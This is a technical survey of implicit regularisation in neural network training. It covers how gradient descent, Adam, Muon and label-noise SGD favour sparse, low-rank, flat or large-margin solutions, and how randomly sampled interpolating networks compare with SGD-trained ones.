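Gradient descent acts on a model's parameters, so writing the same model in a different way can change the result. Return to the regression problem w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, but let each weight be the square of a parameter, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and run gradient flow on u₁ and u₂. By the chain rule, each weight now grows at the rate

4·r·xᵢ·wᵢ,

where r is the error and xᵢ the input. Growth is proportional to the weight's current size, as with compound interest, and the second weight has twice the interest rate of the first because its input is twice as large. If both weights start at α, then w₂/α is always the square of w₁/α.

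A start of α = 1 leads to the fit (1.35, 1.82), close to (1.4, 1.8), where ordinary gradient descent on the weights would end from the same start. With α = 0.01, the fit is (0.16, 2.42), and with α = 0.0001, (0.016, 2.49). A smaller start gives the second weight more time to outgrow the first before the error reaches zero. As α approaches zero, the fit approaches (0, 2.5), which uses only the second weight and has the smallest L1 norm of any perfect fit.

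Gunasekar and colleagues prove this for any number of examples, provided that the limit exists and fits the data. These models are called diagonal networks. Their bias towards sparse fits makes sense because u₁² + u₂² is both the squared L2 norm of the parameters and the sum of the weights, so a bias towards small parameters becomes a bias towards a small L1 norm.

The size of the initial weights matters less for classification with an exponential loss, because the weights eventually grow so large that their starting values become negligible. According to Soudry and colleagues, later work on factorised models with this loss found a limit that doesn't depend on the initial weights, under additional assumptions about how the training directions converge.

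### Matrices and low rank

Multiplying matrices has an effect similar to squaring weights. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Many tables of data are approximately low-rank. Film ratings, for example, may depend on only a few traits of the films and the viewers.

Gunasekar and colleagues tried to recover a 50×50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 linear measurements, far fewer than its 2,500 entries. They wrote the unknown matrix as U multiplied by its own transpose and let U have 50 columns, so the rank was unrestricted. Gradient descent on U recovered the matrix well when it started near zero and took small steps, although infinitely many other matrices fitted the measurements. They conjectured that as the starting point and step size approach zero, gradient descent finds the perfect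 fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. They proved this only for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

Arora, Hu and colleagues tested the conjecture in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) by filling in 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 from some of their entries. With many known entries, gradient descent found solutions close to the minimum nuclear norm. With fewer, it found solutions with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a measure that discounts very small singular values. Products of three or four matrices favoured low rank more strongly than products of two and recovered the missing entries more accurately. The conjecture therefore seemed right only where a small nuclear norm and a low rank lead to the same solution.

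Their theory explains the effect of depth. For a product of N matrices, gradient flow changes each singular value σ at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/N) times the slope of the loss with respect to σ. For a single matrix, the exponent is zero, so the first factor is 1 whatever the size of σ. For two matrices that factor is σ, and for three it is σ^(4/3).

Suppose two singular values start at 0.001, and the loss pulls on both with constant force, twice as hard on the first as on the second. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached 0.50 with a single matrix, 0.032 with a product of two and 0.006 with a product of three. Training a product of matrices therefore tends to add strong directions one after another, and it may fit all the data before the weak ones have grown.

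This growth rule assumes a balanced start, in which neighbouring matrices have matching singular values and directions. Gradient flow preserves this balance, as Menon and Yu (2025) explain in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*. They also calculate the volume of the balanced parameter settings that produce the same matrix. For a fixed size and number of factors, this volume depends only on the matrix's singular values.

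Random choice can have a similar preference. In the simplest case, a number picked uniformly between 0 and 1 is below 0.01 with probability 1%, its square with probability 10%, and its cube with probability 22%. Products of balanced factors are therefore often close to zero. This tendency isn't always strong enough to help, since random fits of some matrix factorisation models predict poorly.

### A preference that no norm describes

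*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) gives a matrix completion problem in which no norm can describe what gradient descent does in these models. As the training loss approaches zero, every norm and quasi-norm (a slightly looser kind of measure) of the solution tends to infinity.

A 2×2 matrix shows how this can happen. Suppose the two off-diagonal entries are known to be 1, the lower right entry is known to be 0, and the upper left entry is missing. Any value fits, and a value of 0 gives a small matrix. The determinant of a 2×2 matrix is the product of its diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, and its absolute value is the product of the singular values. When gradient descent trains the matrix as a product of two or more matrices, the singular values shrink ever more slowly as they approach zero and never reach it, so the determinant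 keeps the sign it had at the start.

If the determinant is positive, the product of the diagonal entries must stay above the product of the off-diagonal entries, and training brings the off-diagonal product close to 1. Once the lower right entry has fallen to 0.01, the upper left entry must therefore be around 100 or more. A perfect fit has a determinant of −1, so gradient flow that keeps the determinant positive can approach zero loss only by sending the upper left entry to infinity.

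The argument doesn't depend on the solution being infinite. If the known lower right entry is 0.01 instead of 0, the solution can be finite, but its upper left entry must be at least 100, even though 0 would fit the data equally well. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* shows that, for any norm, we can choose the lower right entry so that the solution's norm exceeds the minimum by as large a factor as we like. The example is more consistent with a preference for low rank, because an upper left entry of exactly 100 gives the matrix rank 1, the lowest rank that fits the data.

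### Other ways of taking a step

The steepest step is the one that lowers the loss most among steps of a given size, so it depends on how we measure size. Every method so far has used the L2 norm, which gives an ordinary gradient step. If we instead limit the largest change in any single weight, we get sign descent, which moves all the weights by the same amount, with the sign of each weight's gradient determining its direction. On w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, starting from zero, both weights grow equally and reach (1.67, 1.67), the perfect fit whose largest weight is as small as possible.

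Adam resembles sign descent. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient changes slowly, the ratio is close to +1 or −1. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, takes the running average of the gradient matrix and sets all its singular values to 1. This limits the step's spectral norm, its largest singular value.

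In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam separated a small dataset perfectly but hadn't approached the L2 maximum-margin solution after two million passes. Later studies of linear classifiers found that, with a decaying learning rate, Adam instead maximises the margin relative to the largest weight (the L∞ norm), and Muon maximises it relative to the spectral norm.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, February 2026) extended both results from linear models to networks. As with gradient descent, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point of the margin problem. For a network with several weight matrices, Muon's norm is the largest spectral norm among them. Practitioners often use Muon for the matrices and Adam for the remaining parameters. This combination has a mixed norm, and the ratio of the two learning rates determines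 how much each part counts.

The proof assumes that the weights converge in direction and that the limiting direction has a positive margin. It also requires a smooth network, which excludes ordinary ReLU units but allows squared ones. The learning rate must decay faster than t^(1/L−1), where L is the network's degree of homogeneity. Gronich and Vardi trained networks with one hidden layer to tell even from odd digits in 2,048 MNIST images. Gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, Adam and a sign-based method the largest L∞ margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin. Ordinary ReLU networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, showed the same pattern.

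### When Adam has no fixed preference

The requirement on the learning rate is essential. In *Watch Your Step* (November 2026), Gronich and Vardi analysed Adam with learning rates proportional to t^a and found that its implicit bias depends on a. For a three-layer network, the margin relative to the largest weight correctly describes this bias when a is below −0.67. Between −0.67 and −0.17, they could prove this only if the direction of the gradient converges and none of its components vanishes. Above −0.17, the description fails. For every network with more than two layers, a constant learning rate (a = 0) falls in the range where it fails.

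Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, in which old gradients fade at a fixed rate set by a parameter called β₂. When the loss falls quickly enough, recent gradients are so small that the average consists almost entirely of old ones. The relative step sizes of the different weights then stay nearly fixed at values determined by gradients from early in training. As a result, Adam behaves like gradient descent with a separate fixed learning rate for each weight, and it maximises a weighted version of the L2 margin, with weights that depend on the path that training took.

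Training the same network on the same data from a different starting point can therefore change the direction it converges to, even in the limit of infinite training. Gronich and Vardi prove that for deep linear networks, whose units only add up their inputs, no single convex measure describes the stationary points that Adam reaches in this range, which rules out the square of every norm. For linear networks with one unit per layer, they also rule out non-convex measures.

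The same mechanism sets how fast the loss falls. If the loss falls too quickly, the gradients become small relative to earlier ones and the steps shrink, which slows the decline; if it falls too slowly, the steps stay large and the decline speeds up. With the common setting β₂ = 0.999, the loss eventually falls about tenfold every 4,600 steps, whatever the learning rate.

In experiments with three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST digits, the L∞ margin was largest with a = −0.7 and smallest with a constant or slowly decaying learning rate, as the theory predicts. These calculations leave out a small constant that Adam normally adds to its denominator to avoid division by zero. With the usual value of 10⁻⁸, the margins were similar through most of training. Late in training, the constant became large compared with the gradients, and the L2 margin increased as Adam became more like ordinary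 gradient descent. The learning rates still ranked in the same order by L∞ margin at the end. Adam's behaviour in the limit is therefore a poor guide to the network it produces when training stops earlier.

### Estimating an implicit penalty from a trained model

When a training procedure is too complicated for a theorem, its effect may still be measurable. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) treats the trained weights as if they minimised the sum of the training loss and an unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the gradients of the two terms cancel, so the penalty's gradient is the negative of the loss gradient. The researcher chooses a family of possible penalties and finds the one whose gradient best matches this value.

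In the first example, gradient descent passed through (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75) on its way to (1, 2). At (0.75, 1.5), the error is 1.25, so the loss pushes the weights by 1.25·(1, 2) = (1.25, 2.5). A penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² pushes back by λ·(0.75, 1.5), and the two cancel if λ = 1.67. The same calculation gives λ = 5 one step earlier and 0.71 one step later. Stopping early thus has the same effect as an L2 penalty, which is weaker the later we stop.

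Rudoler and colleagues recovered this known effect of early stopping in a linear regression with ten weights. They also trained ReLU networks with explicit L1 and L2 penalties and accurately recovered the strength of each, except when the penalties were very weak or very strong.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was harder to capture with a penalty. In networks trained on MNIST, a single L2 penalty explained only a small part of the loss gradient. Networks retrained with the estimated penalty in place of dropout did not have the same test performance.

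The method measures how training departs from minimising the loss, not which perfect fit it reaches. At (1, 2), the error and the loss gradient are both zero, so the estimated penalty is zero too, even though gradient descent has found the perfect fit with the smallest norm.

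## Do noise and large steps lead training to flat solutions?

Most theorems about the implicit bias of gradient descent assume exact gradients and small or shrinking steps. In practice, people usually train networks with large steps and noisy gradients. Both can move the parameters towards flat solutions, around which the loss rises slowly. The evidence conflicts on whether flat solutions also predict better.

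### Measuring flatness

The earlier model that multiplies its input by a and then by b is a convenient example. With input 1, target 6 and half the squared error as the loss, we have

L = (ab − 6)²/2.

The gradient is zero along the curve of perfect fits, ab = 6, so the second derivatives determine how fast the loss rises nearby. The Hessian is the matrix of these second derivatives, and each of its eigenvalues is the curvature of the loss in one direction. Moving a short distance s from a perfect fit in a direction with curvature S raises the loss by about Ss²/2.

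At each point on our curve, the eigenvalues are 0 along it and a² + b² across it. The fit (2, 3) therefore has a curvature of 13, and (1, 6) has a curvature of 37. The flattest fit with positive weights is at a = b = 2.45, where the curvature is 12.

A large model has as many eigenvalues as parameters, so researchers usually reduce them to one number. The largest eigenvalue, or sharpness, measures the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. The sum of the eigenvalues, or trace, measures how much a small random change to the parameters raises the loss on average.

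### How the step size limits curvature

Suppose the loss is Sx²/2 for a single parameter x. The slope is Sx, so a gradient step with learning rate η changes x to

(1 − ηS)x.

With η = 0.1 and S = 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the parameter jumps across the minimum but gets closer each time. With S = 21, the factor is −1.1 and the jumps grow without limit. The boundary between the two cases is S = 2/η. With several parameters, gradient descent along each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate one-dimensional problem, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η makes it unstable.

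With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. Gradient descent can therefore settle at (2, 3) but not at (1, 6), where even the smallest deviation from the curve would grow. Larger steps rule out more of the sharp solutions.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training in real networks goes past the limit without diverging. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples in every step. The sharpness tended to keep rising as long as it was below 2/η. In a VGG image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

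With larger steps, the sharpness soon reached the limit. In a small network with η = 0.01, it climbed to 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth in the steepest direction. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, then resumed its decline with many small rises. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, which is called the edge of stability. When Cohen and colleagues reduced the learning rate partway through another run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new, higher limit. Large steps thus limit the sharpness, which gradient descent by itself tends to increase.

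### Why the oscillations don't grow forever

The model with two weights shows what stops the oscillations. Let r = 6 − ab be the current error. One gradient step changes a to a + ηrb and b to b + ηra. If we square both and subtract, the terms with 2ηrab cancel, so the step multiplies a² − b² by

1 − η²r².

On the curve, the square of the sharpness is (a² − b²)² + 144, so a smaller difference between a² and b² means a flatter solution. With tiny steps, the factor is so close to 1 that the difference hardly changes before the error reaches zero. But when the error keeps flipping between positive and negative, every step reduces the difference.

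Suppose η is 0.1 and training starts just off the curve, near a perfect fit with a sharpness of 21. The error grows to about 0.9, while the sharpness falls below 20. The oscillations then die out, and gradient descent settles at about (1.46, 4.11), with a sharpness of 19. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a different simple function and rigorously explains why training on it ends just below the limit.

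For a general network, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average over the oscillations. If the weights are displaced by x from their average position w in the steepest direction u, the gradient is approximately

∇L(w) + xSu + (x²/2)∇S(w).

The second term changes sign with x, so it averages to zero. The third term has a nonzero average because x² is never negative. It pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and the push gets stronger as the oscillations grow. At the edge of stability, this push must cancel the sharpness's tendency to rise, which determines the average size of x². The average path is then the one gradient descent would take if we removed the part of each step that changes the sharpness.

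The derivation is informal, but its predictions are accurate. For a Vision Transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the predicted path stayed close to the real one, while the path of gradient descent with infinitely small steps moved far from it. The theory covers only full-batch training, but it extends to RMSProp (Adam without momentum), which tends to move towards regions with lower curvature, where it can take larger steps.

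### Noise after the loss reaches zero

SGD estimates each step from a few examples, so its steps are noisy. But when the model fits the data perfectly under squared loss, the gradient of every example is zero. The noise is then zero too, so plain SGD stays at the first perfect fit it reaches.

Label noise keeps the weights moving. At each step, we add a fresh random value of +σ or −σ to the target. In the two-weight model, the error r is then never zero for long, so the factor 1 − η²r² continues to shrink the difference between a² and b². With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the difference halves roughly every 6,000 steps, and the weights drift along the curve towards a = b. A learning rate ten times smaller makes the drift about a hundred times slower.

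Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved a general version. Training with label noise and batches of B examples comes close to a point where the gradient of the loss plus a penalty is nearly zero. For small learning rates, the penalty is

(ησ²/4B) × trace of the Hessian.

Larger steps, stronger noise and smaller batches all increase the pressure to reduce curvature. The random jitter in a direction with curvature S has a variance of (ησ²/B)/(2 − ηS), so both the jitter and the pressure grow as S approaches 2/η. At 90% of that limit, the pressure is ten times as strong as in a nearly flat direction.

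Li, Wang and Arora describe the same drift for very small learning rates η in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021). The drift moves the weights along one connected set of solutions and takes on the order of 1/η² steps to have a substantial effect. Jumping from one region to another would take exponentially long.

The drift changes only the weights in the two-weight model, but in a diagonal network it also changes the predictions. In the earlier regression problem, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 with w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², the trace at a perfect fit is 4w₁ + 16w₂. Label noise therefore moves the weights towards (5, 0), where the trace is 20, whereas gradient descent from a tiny start moves them towards (0, 2.5), where it is 40. Both fits use only one weight, but their predictions differ on most new inputs.

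For these networks, the trace is a weighted L1 norm, with weights that depend on the data. Li and colleagues show that minimising this norm helps when few of the true weights are non-zero. With k non-zero weights out of d, training with label noise needs a number of examples proportional to k·ln d from any starting point, while gradient descent starting from large weights needs a number proportional to d. For k = 10 and d = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that is about 92 examples compared with 10,000.

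Damian and colleagues also tested whether label noise can improve a network that fits its training data but generalises poorly. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 until both fitted all the training images. The first was trained with full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The second had learned random labels before the true ones and had 48%. They then continued training both with SGD, flipping labels at random with probability 0.2. The first network reached the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within one percentage point of it. The trace fell as test accuracy rose.

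These results don't carry over directly to the noise in ordinary SGD, because the theorem depends on the particular pattern of label noise, which is strongest in the directions where the loss is most curved. For other kinds of noise, there may be no fixed penalty, and Damian and colleagues give an example in which ordinary SGD cycles forever. Noise also isn't essential for good prediction, since Geiping and colleagues (2022) matched SGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with full-batch training by adding explicit regularisation.

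### One flat region or many sharp ones

The probability that a random interpolator is flat depends on the total volume of the low-loss regions around flat solutions, compared with the total around sharp ones. If a flat solution's region is twice as wide as a sharp solution's in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is about 10³⁰¹ times as large. Most random interpolators can still be sharp if there are enough sharp solutions.

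This happens in the binary perceptron, a linear classifier in which each of n weights is either +1 or −1. In the ordinary version, the weighted sum of the inputs must lie on the correct side of a threshold for every training example. In the symmetric version, it must lie within a fixed distance of zero. The examples are random and there is no teacher, so the model can be used to study which solutions exist and which ones an algorithm finds, but not how well they predict. Because the weights take only two values, the counterpart of a flat region is a cluster of solutions that differ from each other in only a few weights.

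Physicists predicted in 1989 that typical solutions are far apart. Mathematicians first proved this for the symmetric binary perceptron, and *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) extended the result to the ordinary one. Nearly every solution is isolated, so at least a fixed fraction of the weights must change to reach any other solution. This is true however small the ratio of examples to weights, as long as the ratio stays fixed as the number of weights grows.

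To see why, suppose we flip k of the n weights in a solution. Each weighted sum changes by an amount of order √k, while the sums are spread over a range of order √n. Each example therefore has a probability of order √(k/n) of landing on the wrong side of a limit. If the number of examples is proportional to n, the chance that none of them does is at most about exp(−c√(nk)) for some positive c. When k is a small enough fraction of n, this chance remains tiny even after multiplying by the number of ways to choose which weights to flip.

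Yet efficient algorithms find solutions when there are few examples per weight. In *Binary perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved that a rare, connected cluster of solutions stretches across almost the whole space of weights, and that an efficient algorithm can find solutions in it. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied stable algorithms, whose output hardly changes when the data changes by a tiny random amount. They showed that any stable algorithm that almost always finds a solution almost never finds an isolated one. Many algorithms therefore have to avoid the typical solutions, which are isolated, to find solutions reliably.

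The reason is that a tiny change to the data can destroy an isolated solution or create others near it. A stable algorithm would still give nearly the same output, but Gong and colleagues prove that exactly one solution is not guaranteed to lie near that output.

A solution picked uniformly at random from those of a binary perceptron is therefore almost certainly isolated, while a reliable stable algorithm almost certainly finds one that isn't. The linear classifiers with continuous weights that Chen and El Alaoui studied have a single connected solution set, but gradient descent also reached solutions far from typical there.

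### Flatness without a change in the function

The curve ab = 6 shows why flatness can't determine how well a model predicts. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 changes the fit (2, 3) to (20, 0.3). The sharpness rises from 13 to about 400, but the model computes the same function.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that the same trick works in ReLU networks. Multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive number and dividing those of the next layer by it leaves every output unchanged. Any solution whose Hessian isn't zero therefore has equivalent versions with arbitrarily high sharpness. The rescaled versions also form a connected region of infinite volume around every non-trivial solution, so measuring the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't solve the problem. A prior that makes very large weights improbable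 keeps the volume finite, but the result then depends on the prior.

This objection shows that a sharp solution can predict well, but not whether flat solutions always do. Theorists have used flatness to prove bounds on the error in a few settings, such as ReLU networks with one hidden layer and diagonal networks. According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), these bounds are still sensitive to rescaling.

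Correlations in trained networks don't settle the question either. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a comparison of more than 40 possible predictors of test performance, in which measures of sharpness performed best. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), which focuses mostly on transformers, reports that sharpness correlates more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with accuracy. In several cases, sharper solutions did better on data from a different source than the training set. Cohen and colleagues also explain that with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, sharpness usually falls late in training simply because the margins have grown.

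### A flattest solution that only memorises

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked whether the flattest interpolators always predict well. Their inputs are strings of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct label is the product of the first two. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, and they measure flatness by the trace.

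If the units have no biases (constant terms), every flattest interpolator predicts well once the number of examples is somewhat larger than d. The proof shows that a small trace forces the weights to be small in a suitable norm, which limits how complex the function can be.

Adding biases breaks this guarantee, because one hidden unit can then respond to a single training example and to no other possible input. A network with one such unit per example fits all the training data but outputs zero everywhere else, so it gets every unseen input wrong. Another network, with only four active units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, is always right. Both networks are as flat as an interpolator can be.

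The two networks have the same trace because, at zero squared error, the trace depends only on how sensitive the outputs on the training examples are to the weights. In both networks, exactly one hidden unit is active on each training example, and its incoming and outgoing weights are balanced to make this sensitivity as low as possible. What the units do on other inputs doesn't affect the trace.

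Wen and colleagues then trained such networks on 100 examples with d = 30, using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Without biases, it found a network that predicted perfectly. With biases, it found a solution that was flatter than the one from gradient descent with weight decay but predicted much worse.

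A third design uses a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden units' outputs to a fixed total size. This design also has a flattest solution that only memorises the training data, yet SAM found networks that predicted almost perfectly. Flatness can't explain that success, because the good and bad solutions are equally flat. Some other feature of the training must favour the good ones.

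### Why more data can lead to sharper solutions

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) compared networks trained on different amounts of data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is a possible solution to the problem of fitting those 60. Test accuracy was 97.7% for the networks trained on all the images and 67.5% for those trained on 60.

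Fan and colleagues estimated the volume around a solution by moving away from it in 500 random directions and measuring how far they could go before the training loss exceeded 0.1. When they computed the loss on just the 60 images, the low-loss region was much smaller around the full-data solution than around the solution trained on those images, so the better solution was the sharper one. Training on 60 images never found it, as we would expect if training favours large regions.

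Adding data shrinks nearly all the regions, but those of the small-data solutions shrink faster because these solutions soon misclassify some of the new images. On MNIST, the distance from the trained solution to the edge of its region falls roughly like D^(−0.18), where D is the number of examples, so a thousand times as much data reduces this distance to about 28% of its original value. The region's volume depends on this distance raised to the power of the number of parameters, so the volume shrinks enormously.

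With the amount of data fixed, flatter solutions tended to predict better. SAM found larger regions than AdamW (Adam with decoupled weight decay) and modestly improved test accuracy. Smaller batches had a similar effect. Solutions trained with additional wrong labels had smaller regions and predicted worse.

Arithmetic modulo 97 was an exception. Networks trained on it first fit the training data and only much later start to predict well, a delay known as grokking. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose sharply, but the volume of the region around the solution shrank steadily. Earlier work suggests that the final networks use a simple rule based on the cyclic structure of the problem, so a simple function can occupy a narrow region of parameter space.

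With enough data, the solutions that training found for modular arithmetic no longer had the largest regions, and the same happened on a task with spiral-shaped data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be enough of these small regions to make their total volume large. Their method can't test this, because it measures one region at a time and includes only the points that a straight line from the solution can reach without leaving the region. In high dimensions, the longest of the 500 distances also dominates the estimate.

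## Do randomly sampled networks predict as well as trained ones?

We can't tell how much volume all the good solutions fill together by measuring the region around one of them. Guess-and-check avoids this problem because it draws from the whole solution set, sampling each region in proportion to its volume. It also uses no gradients. If we use both guessing and SGD to find perfect fits with the same network design and training set, any difference between the two groups' average test accuracy must come from the way SGD searches.

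### The price of guessing

Flipping a fair coin for each of n two-way labels gets them all right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in 65,536 for 16 images and about one in 4.3 billion for 32. Collecting 2,000 perfect fits would take about 131 million sets of guesses for 16 images and 8.6 trillion for 32. With ten categories instead of two, a single perfect fit to 16 images would take about 10¹⁶ sets of guesses.

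Random networks can be less likely than coin flips to fit a training set with two classes, because some of them give every image the same label. They can also be much more likely to fit it, since they tend to give similar images the same label. If the random networks that fit the training set are 83% accurate on new images, adding one more image raises the number of networks that must be sampled to find a fit by only about a fifth, since most of those that fit the earlier images also fit the new one. If they are hardly better than chance, adding an image nearly doubles the number.

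The computation required therefore depends on the task, but it grows so quickly that most of these experiments have been limited to two classes and a few dozen images. The general bound that Buzaglo and colleagues proved for random interpolators gives no useful guarantee for such small training sets, for example one with 16 examples.

### A first comparison

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used guess-and-check in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* to test whether networks need the implicit bias of gradient descent, and proposed the volume hypothesis under that name. They trained versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. These networks had more than 10,000 parameters, and the training sets had 2 to 32 images. For guess-and-check, they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1.

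The networks were large enough that Chiang and colleagues could find weights that fitted all the training images but misclassified 10,000 test images. Yet randomly sampled networks that fitted the training images had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD, and much higher than that of linear models. Wider networks did better.

They also tried two gradient-free searches that need less compute than guessing. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random points near the best solution so far. These methods let them use more images and classes, and the test accuracy was again similar to SGD's.

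Those two searches show that a network can predict well without gradients, but they don't test the volume hypothesis, as Chiang and colleagues acknowledge. A search that moves through neighbouring settings and keeps the improvements stops at the first perfect fit on its path, and it need not reach different parts of the solution set in proportion to their volume.

A more serious complication is that Chiang and colleagues compared guess-and-check with SGD only among networks with similar training losses. They first rescaled each layer to a fixed norm, so that a low loss meant a large normalised margin and not just large weights. They say that SGD would do much better than guess-and-check if the networks were not grouped by loss, because most random interpolators have high losses.

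Suppose that networks with large margins have 95% test accuracy and networks with small margins have 80%, whether we sample them at random or train them with SGD. If 5% of random interpolators and 90% of trained networks have large margins, the average accuracy is 80.8% for the random interpolators and 93.5% for the trained networks. Comparing only networks with equal margins would hide this difference, and the theorems on gradient descent suggest that any advantage of SGD should come from finding larger margins.

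### The starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and compared average accuracy over all the interpolators. In their main example, LeNet networks classified MNIST images as zeros or sevens, with eight training images of each digit. They collected 2,000 interpolators with each method and tested them on all 2,008 zeros and sevens in the test set. SGD made 60 passes through the training images, two images at a time, with a fixed learning rate and no weight decay.

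With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8%. Peleg and Hein then switched to Kaiming initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU networks. It draws a layer's weights from a narrower range when each unit has more inputs, which keeps signals at a similar size from layer to layer. SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check's hardly changed.

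The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check in ReLU networks without constant terms, because rescaling a layer doesn't change any label. Drawing weights from −0.2 to 0.2 therefore produces the same classifiers just as often as drawing them from −1 to 1. Peleg and Hein's networks had constant terms, so this isn't strictly true of them, but their random interpolators had similar accuracy at every scale they tried.

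SGD depends on the size of the outputs as well as their sign. Let u be a network's output on a training example, multiplied by the label. The gradient of the logistic loss contains the factor 1/(1 + exp(u)), which is close to zero when u is large. Suppose the weights are between −1 and 1, and an example has just landed on the correct side of the boundary with u = 20. The factor is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the example has almost no further influence. Dividing the weights in all five layers by five divides the output by 5⁵ = 3,125. Now u is 0.0064 and the factor is 0.498, so SGD keeps adjusting the weights and moves the boundary further from the example.

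Peleg and Hein confirmed this by tracking the gradient during training. With the large starting weights, the gradient became tiny early on, and SGD practically stopped as soon as it had fitted the images. The earlier study had thus compared random interpolators with networks that had barely trained after reaching zero error.

The same pattern appeared for threes and fives, for two pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, and for training sets of 4 and 32 images. Peleg and Hein also examined properly initialised networks after a single pass of SGD, when their normalised losses were still about as high as those of random interpolators. The trained networks still predicted better than random ones with the same loss, so margins, at least as this loss measures them, don't explain all of SGD's advantage. Farhang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by comparing pairs of sampled and trained networks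 with nearly equal margins.

An accuracy of 82.8% from 16 images is still far above the 50% expected from a coin toss. No optimiser was involved, so the network's design must already favour functions that suit these images. Whether the result supports the volume hypothesis depends on what counts as predicting well, because networks that beat chance by a wide margin fill much of the solution set, but few match properly trained networks.

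### Training a network that already fits

In a more direct test with the 16 images, Peleg and Hein used 500 random interpolators for zeros and sevens as starting points for SGD. With training, their average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%, and nearly every network improved.

The starting networks already had zero training error, so the improvement came entirely from moving between perfect fits. SGD could keep changing the networks because the logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow. If the networks that SGD tends to reach filled most of the solution set, most of the 500 random starting points would already have been among them. Peleg and Hein conclude that SGD moves to a smaller part of the solution set, where networks predict better.

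Networks that started from a perfect fit ended up with similar accuracy and normalised loss to those that SGD trained from ordinary random weights.

### A conclusion that depended on the yardstick

Chiang and colleagues found that random interpolators improve as networks get wider, which would mean that good solutions take up a growing share of the volume. Peleg and Hein traced this finding to how the earlier study normalised the loss.

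Chiang and colleagues divided a network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how fast the output can change as the input moves. This rate is called the Lipschitz constant. If g(x) is the output on an image x, K is the Lipschitz constant, and z is any point on the decision boundary, where the output is zero, then

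|g(x)| = |g(x) − g(z)| ≤ K·‖x − z‖.

The distance from the image to the boundary is therefore at least |g(x)|/K. Since K is hard to compute exactly, Peleg and Hein used the steepest slope they found at any training or test image. This can underestimate K, so their normalised output is only an approximate guide to the distance.

The product of Frobenius norms is also an upper limit on K, but it can be far too high for wide networks. A layer whose singular values all equal 1 never stretches an input, yet its Frobenius norm is 5 if it has 25 singular values and 10 if it has 100. Using the wider layer therefore halves the normalised output, even if the boundary is just as far from the images.

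At a fixed loss, wider random interpolators were more accurate under the Frobenius normalisation but less accurate under the Lipschitz normalisation. A likely reason is that each normalisation shifts the losses as the width changes, so the same range of losses covers a different part of the population at each width. For example, a range that contains typical narrow networks may contain only unusually good wide ones.

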